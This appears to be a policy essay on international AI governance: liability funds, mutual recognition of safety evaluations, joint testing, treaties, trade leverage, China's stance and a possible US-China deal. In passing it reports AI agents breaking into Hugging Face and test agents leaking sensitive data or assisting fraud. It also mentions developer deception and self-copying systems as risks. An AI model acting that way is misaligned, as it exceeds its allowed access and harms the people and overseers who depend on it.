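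Suppose developers with combined revenue of €300 billion a year paid 0.1 per cent of it into a fund. The fund would receive €300 million a year, enough to pay 1,000 injured patients €300,000 each. A cyberattack that caused €15 billion of damage would use up 50 years of contributions. Governments would then have to decide whether to pay the rest. Tran questions whether taxpayers should carry the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly benefit the public.

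Countries also value injuries differently. If the fund paid by local standards, a Kenyan patient might receive a small fraction of what a Portuguese patient received for the same injury from the same model. A single scale would be fairer, but it could pay some people far more than their own courts would award, and governments would have to agree on it. Most of the money would have to come from American and Chinese developers, whose governments see each other as rivals in AI and have little reason to accept costs that the other might avoid. Even for nuclear accidents, a treaty on a shared international fund that governments adopted in 1997 took effect only in 2015.

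## Agreements between states

A regulator in Brussels or Santiago cannot inspect training records in California, but American authorities can. Governments that want safer models so have reason to seek an agreement with the developer's government, or with one another. The main proposals for such agreements differ most in what they require of the US government, whose officials reject any global regulator for AI.

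| Design | What governments would do | What it needs from Washington | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Accept one another's tests or approvals | Nothing if a regulator accepts American evidence on its own, but consent for a two-way deal | Apparently no agreement for frontier models |
| Joint testing | Test models together and share methods | Freedom for American developers to share their models | Ten members and three joint exercises |
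| Treaty | Promise to follow common rules | Ratification, if the rules are to bind the United States | One treaty, not yet in force |
| Jurisdictional certification | Refuse AI products from countries that fail an international audit | Acceptance of the audit | A proposal |

### Accepting American evidence

Mutual recognition is common in trade. For example, the EU and the United States rely on each other's inspections of many medicine factories. They reached this arrangement only after years of auditing each other's inspectors.

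An AI regulator could start accepting foreign compliance documents on its own, without an agreement between states. The AI Act lets a developer that has not signed the Code of Practice show compliance by other adequate means, so the AI Office could accept documents written for California's SB 53 as part of the evidence. Chile could write the same option into its law. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) calls this kind of goal functional equivalence, in which countries use different rules and methods to reach the same level of security and accountability. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict.

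Governments could save developers a lot of money by accepting a shared evaluation. Suppose twenty governments each required a €2 million evaluation of the same model. The developer would spend €40 million, mostly on repeated work. If all twenty accepted one evaluation and each added a €200,000 test for its own concerns, such as medical advice in the local language, the developer would spend €6 million.

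How much a European regulator could accept depends on the duty:

| Duty | EU requirement | Nearest American measure | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A plan for systemic risks, sent to the AI Office | SB 53's published plan for catastrophic risks | Harmful manipulation, unpublished details, and some models below 10²⁶ operations |
| Incident reporting | Under the Code, a first report within 2 to 15 days | SB 53's report to California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | A copy for the AI Office, and many incidents that injure nobody |
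| Outside evaluation | Under the Code, independent evaluation of the most advanced models, with exceptions | Voluntary CAISI tests | The results, the methods, and risks that CAISI does not test for |

The Code and SB 53 match best on safety frameworks. The Code makes developers plan for four dangers, and SB 53 covers versions of all but harmful manipulation. The AI Office could accept most of a plan written for SB 53 and ask for a supplement on manipulation, though American officials would probably attack the supplement as a rule about speech.

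The rules on incident reports are less alike than their deadlines. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception of the developer that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether SB 53 would have required a report. California's regulator and the AI Office could share a form, but the AI Office would still need its own definition of an incident.

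The gap is widest for outside evaluation, which SB 53 does not require. In September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The promise is voluntary, but a federal reporting rule may follow. Trump has since given a new task force 120 days to recommend a federal response, and TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that the task force's work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches.

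Recognition also carries a risk, because if twenty governments relied on the same test, all of them would miss any problem it failed to detect. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings in which evaluators obtained them. A regulator that accepts American evidence should therefore keep the power to ask for more. It should also avoid naming SB 53 as the only acceptable standard, since Congress may override the state law.

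A two-way recognition agreement would need the consent of the US federal government, which has more reason to agree to this design than to the other three. Recognition would address the American complaint about duplicated tests without putting a foreign official in charge of a Californian company. But the United States currently has no compulsory federal test for other countries to recognise.

### Testing models together

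The closest thing to a shared testing system is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government testing bodies. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members later renamed it and made the UK coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

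So far it has mainly produced advice on evaluation methods. In July 2026 members completed their first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guidance as a complement to an American government document. Canada's institute has separately argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can while holding back details that would help people misuse a model. A regulator deciding whether to accept a foreign test would need evaluators to be that open.

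The members have also run three joint exercises, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the results of the third, which tested AI agents. In one part, testers used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether two models would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. The safer model behaved safely in at most 57 per cent of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35 per cent. An earlier exercise using ordinary conversations had found rates of about 99 per cent, but it involved different models and topics, so the comparison is only suggestive. The testers also had two AI models grade the agents' behaviour. The graders disagreed with human reviewers 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient.

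These findings help institutes design better tests, but a hospital cannot use them to choose a product because the testers kept the models' names secret. The network sets no pass mark, and it cannot make a developer submit a model or change one. The United States remains a member, but it is not on the lists of participants for this exercise or for an earlier multilingual one, described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry.

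Even voluntary testing depends on the US government's goodwill. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

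The British government then restored at least some access through talks. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

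The United States also gains from this arrangement. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). British testers may find dangers that CAISI lacks the staff to look for. This gives Washington a practical reason to allow them access after its own review, though not before.

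### Treaties and political declarations

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States signed the day it opened, under President Biden. By June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan and the UK (Council of Europe, 2026).

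Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states, which do not include the EU. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote and changes to national law, and governments may be wary of the conference of parties that would interpret the convention and monitor how they apply it. A state that has signed but not ratified gets credit for supporting the convention and only has to avoid defeating its purpose.

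The convention would do little to bind foreign developers even if it were in force. During the negotiations, the United States asked for private companies to be exempt, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*. The final text lets each state either apply the convention's obligations to companies or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway promised to apply the main obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU said it would carry out its obligations through the AI Act, so its ratification gave developers no major new duty. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private activity to limit the convention's effect.

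A narrower treaty might achieve more. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, and to make sure they are enforced. Possible red lines include letting AI control nuclear weapons and releasing systems that copy themselves without permission. Less than a month before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement.

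In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) explain why many Americans would oppose such a treaty. They argue that countries disagree about what "safe" means, that limits on a model can become limits on speech, and that hostile states would sign and then cheat while the United States kept its word. To detect cheating, inspectors would need deep access to models and code that companies and governments regard as secret.

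Red lines partly avoid the first two problems, since states need not share a political philosophy to oppose AI control of nuclear weapons. Cheating is a harder problem, but inspectors could look for computers as well as code. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, a narrower supply chain than the one for nuclear materials. Inspectors could count the chips and check large data centres for undeclared training. Belfield concedes that these inspections would be much less useful if developers learned to train leading models with less computing power or on scattered machines. Inspections also couldn't reveal how someone uses a model that is already trained.

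The UK is seeking a looser agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts the group's summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage the risks; and the public should benefit. The AI Security Institute is to publish draft technical standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

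These aims resemble the EU Code's duties, but Burnham has not said they would be binding. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports that 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 consistently described AI in cooperative terms. The group's 2019 AI principles are explicitly non-binding, and developers have ignored even more cooperative language without penalty.

The G20 usually works by consensus, so Trump can effectively veto any proposal if he takes part and opposes it. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The other members could go ahead without him, as they did when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 despite an American boycott. An agreement without the United States could still commit twenty governments to the same incident form and testing standard, but American developers would not have to use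 either unless those governments put them into law. Burnham himself has said that the world cannot wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

### Refusing products from uncertified countries

A treaty can also penalise countries that stay outside it. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organisation that would set minimum standards, audit whether governments enforced them on their own companies, and certify the countries that did. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

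The model comes partly from aviation. An international body audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and other governments can refuse flights from a country with poor supervision, so foreign inspectors don't have to examine every aircraft. With a similar system for AI, Chile would not have to test Californian models itself, and American companies would stay under American regulators, which should appeal to officials who care about sovereignty. Belfield proposes a version based on chips alone, in which only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips.

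Both versions work much better if the United States joins. American companies design most advanced AI chips, so without American participation a ban on chip exports to uncertified countries would have little force, and it could hardly punish the United States. An import ban on the United States would mainly hurt the countries that imposed it. The Portuguese hospital in the earlier example would have to stop using its diagnostic software because the model inside came from California. Under Trager's full proposal, it might also have to give up an American scanner that contained AI.

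Members would probably exempt American products rather than ban them. The scheme would then exclude only countries too weak to object, and it would give the United States no reason to join. The US Trade Representative could also respond to an import ban with tariffs.

A coalition could make the design less strict by certifying companies as well as countries. An American developer that accepted an independent audit could then keep selling to members even if its government had refused to take part. Somebody other than the American government would have to supervise the developer, so the coalition would lose the main advantage of certifying countries. But certifying a company would need only that company's consent, and members could begin with hospitals, banks and public bodies, which they already regulate.

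### Chip machines, memory and customers as leverage

Several American allies make products that the AI industry cannot easily replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and materials. Some writers want these countries to bargain together but disagree about what they should seek.

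After the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5, Judith Dada proposed in *The Economist* a coalition to secure its members' access to the best American models. According to guywj's summary in *The Future’s Not Set*, the coalition would do this by combining Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise.

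Leicht, who opposes using middle powers' markets to constrain developers, also wants access and a share of the economic gains. He wants allies to make themselves useful to the American supply chain, so that the United States would lose something by shutting them out. In an interview with Reed (2026), he discussed a more radical option, in which allied democracies would build their own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, but he does not expect this to happen. The project would need about 3 million advanced American chips and, at first, American coding agents, and the US government could withhold both.

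Researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed in 2025 that middle powers agree to use trade to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries outside the agreement and impose heavier sanctions on any country that pursued dangerous research. This would put pressure on the United States and China to join.

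These aims conflict. If South Korea threatened to withhold memory chips, Washington could offer it guaranteed access to American models. That would give Dada's coalition what it wanted, but Conjecture and ControlAI's coalition would lose a member without gaining any limit on development. A government has to decide which aim to pursue before it makes the threat. It could partly serve both by asking for access and for its own institute to test each model first, but it would still have to choose if Washington offered access without the tests.

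A coalition of countries could put more pressure on a developer by restricting market access than the EU could alone, but it could easily lose that advantage if members left. The invented developer from earlier has a turnover of €60 billion and a 30 per cent profit margin, and would rather leave the EU for a year than accept a redesign costing €5 billion. Suppose the EU and other countries that together accounted for 40 per cent of its turnover all required the redesign. Leaving them for a year would cost the developer €7.2 billion in profit, so it would do the redesign. But if the United States persuaded members with 15 per cent of turnover to drop out, leaving the rest would cost only €4.5 billion, and the developer could refuse again. For the redesign to be cheaper than leaving for a year, the coalition must account for at least about 28 per cent of turnover.

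The United States has many ways to persuade members to leave an agreement. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security relationships. A country that depends on American troops or intelligence would have its security at stake as well as its AI rules. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and would be an easy target for licence conditions.

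ASML's history supports this warning. The Netherlands controls exports of a machine that nobody else can make, yet guywj points out that this brought more American pressure and almost no influence, because the United States could retaliate in so many other areas. Washington could also stop ASML's production, because the machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego. Guywj replies that no real coalition has tried pooling these strengths, and that a failed attempt would cost far less than $500 billion. That is a fair argument for trying when the aim is access, but a threat that provokes tariffs or loses existing access would cost much more than guywj assumes.

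Countries can also lose this leverage by using it. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Liu recounts, South Korea built up its own suppliers. The United States could support its own memory maker, Micron, in the same way. A halt in new machines or memory would also slow future data centres without shutting down existing ones, so it would be a poor response to a dangerous model that already exists.

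Washington is also trying to organise these suppliers itself. Its Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department seems to know whether it sent the letter. Brookings observes that the draft does not mention China, so American officials could use the same wording against a coalition of allies. It opposes any use of supply-chain strengths as threats, and hopes that mutual dependence will make both sides more restrained.

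### What China says and does

China presents itself as a supporter of international AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backs a UN institution for AI and a system for testing models according to their risk. It also states that companies supplying AI abroad should strictly obey local law, so on paper China accepts the principle behind the EU's AI Act. The initiative opposes exclusive groups and unilateral coercion in the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American chip controls.

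In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Many governments may join for technology and training rather than safety rules. An organisation based on China's stated principles would be unlikely to certify countries or exclude those that fail an audit, because China objects to that kind of exclusion.

Chinese experts have gone further than their government. A November 2026 report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, recommends that countries coordinate their model tests, check whether developers keep their safety commitments, and respond to incidents together. It also recommends that states set danger thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut systems down. The report shows what Chinese specialists can recommend publicly, but it states that it does not represent any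 country's position, so it does not show what Beijing would sign.

Chinese companies have not always followed the principle of obeying local law. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Chinese government could support its own principle by telling developers to answer foreign regulators, and it would have to give up little to do so.

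On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents, AsiaOne reported. Developers would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. The controls would not cover use through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or technology already made public through open-source releases. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

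A Chilean hospital could therefore keep using a Chinese chatbot over the internet, but might need the Chinese government's approval to run a restricted model on its own computers, where patient data would be safer. A foreign institute that wanted to examine the model itself might need that approval too. The draft is milder than the American order that cut off access to Fable 5, but both mean that a foreign regulator's access to a leading model may depend on a licence from the developer's government.

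### If Washington and Beijing agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading AI developers. Brookings cites South Korean government figures that count 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025, compared with eight from South Korea, which has one of the strongest AI industries outside those two countries. If both governments required dangerous-capability tests before release, people in other countries, such as Chile, would benefit without their own governments having to threaten anyone. American developers could also no longer argue that safety testing would let China take the lead.

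The United States and China have some basis for talks. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position, which suggests that Washington is now the more reluctant side. But each side would need to know that the other was not cheating. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that South Korea, Singapore and India could gain influence as trusted certifiers between two rivals that cannot verify each other's claims. Singapore already leads some of the testing network's work. Both powers would still have to open their most secret models to a third country, and either might suspect it of leaking to the other.

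An agreement could also leave other countries worse off in some respects. The two governments would probably concentrate on what threatens them most, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They would have little reason to include unsafe medical advice in Portuguese or sexual deepfakes of Kenyan schoolgirls. They might keep the test results to themselves. They might also agree to stop the strongest models and chips from spreading, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty let five states keep their weapons while the others promised never to acquire any. Both governments already restrict, or plan to restrict, what foreigners may do with some of their countries' models.

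A narrow agreement between the United States and China on dangers that could kill people everywhere would be better than none, even if no other country had a vote. Other governments would keep their authority over what companies sell in their territory, and could regulate medical advice and deepfakes as before. They could also ask for specific terms during the negotiations, such as copies of incident reports and a summary of each test. Their case would be stronger if they had already agreed on a common incident form and testing method, because the two powers could adopt those instead of inventing their own.
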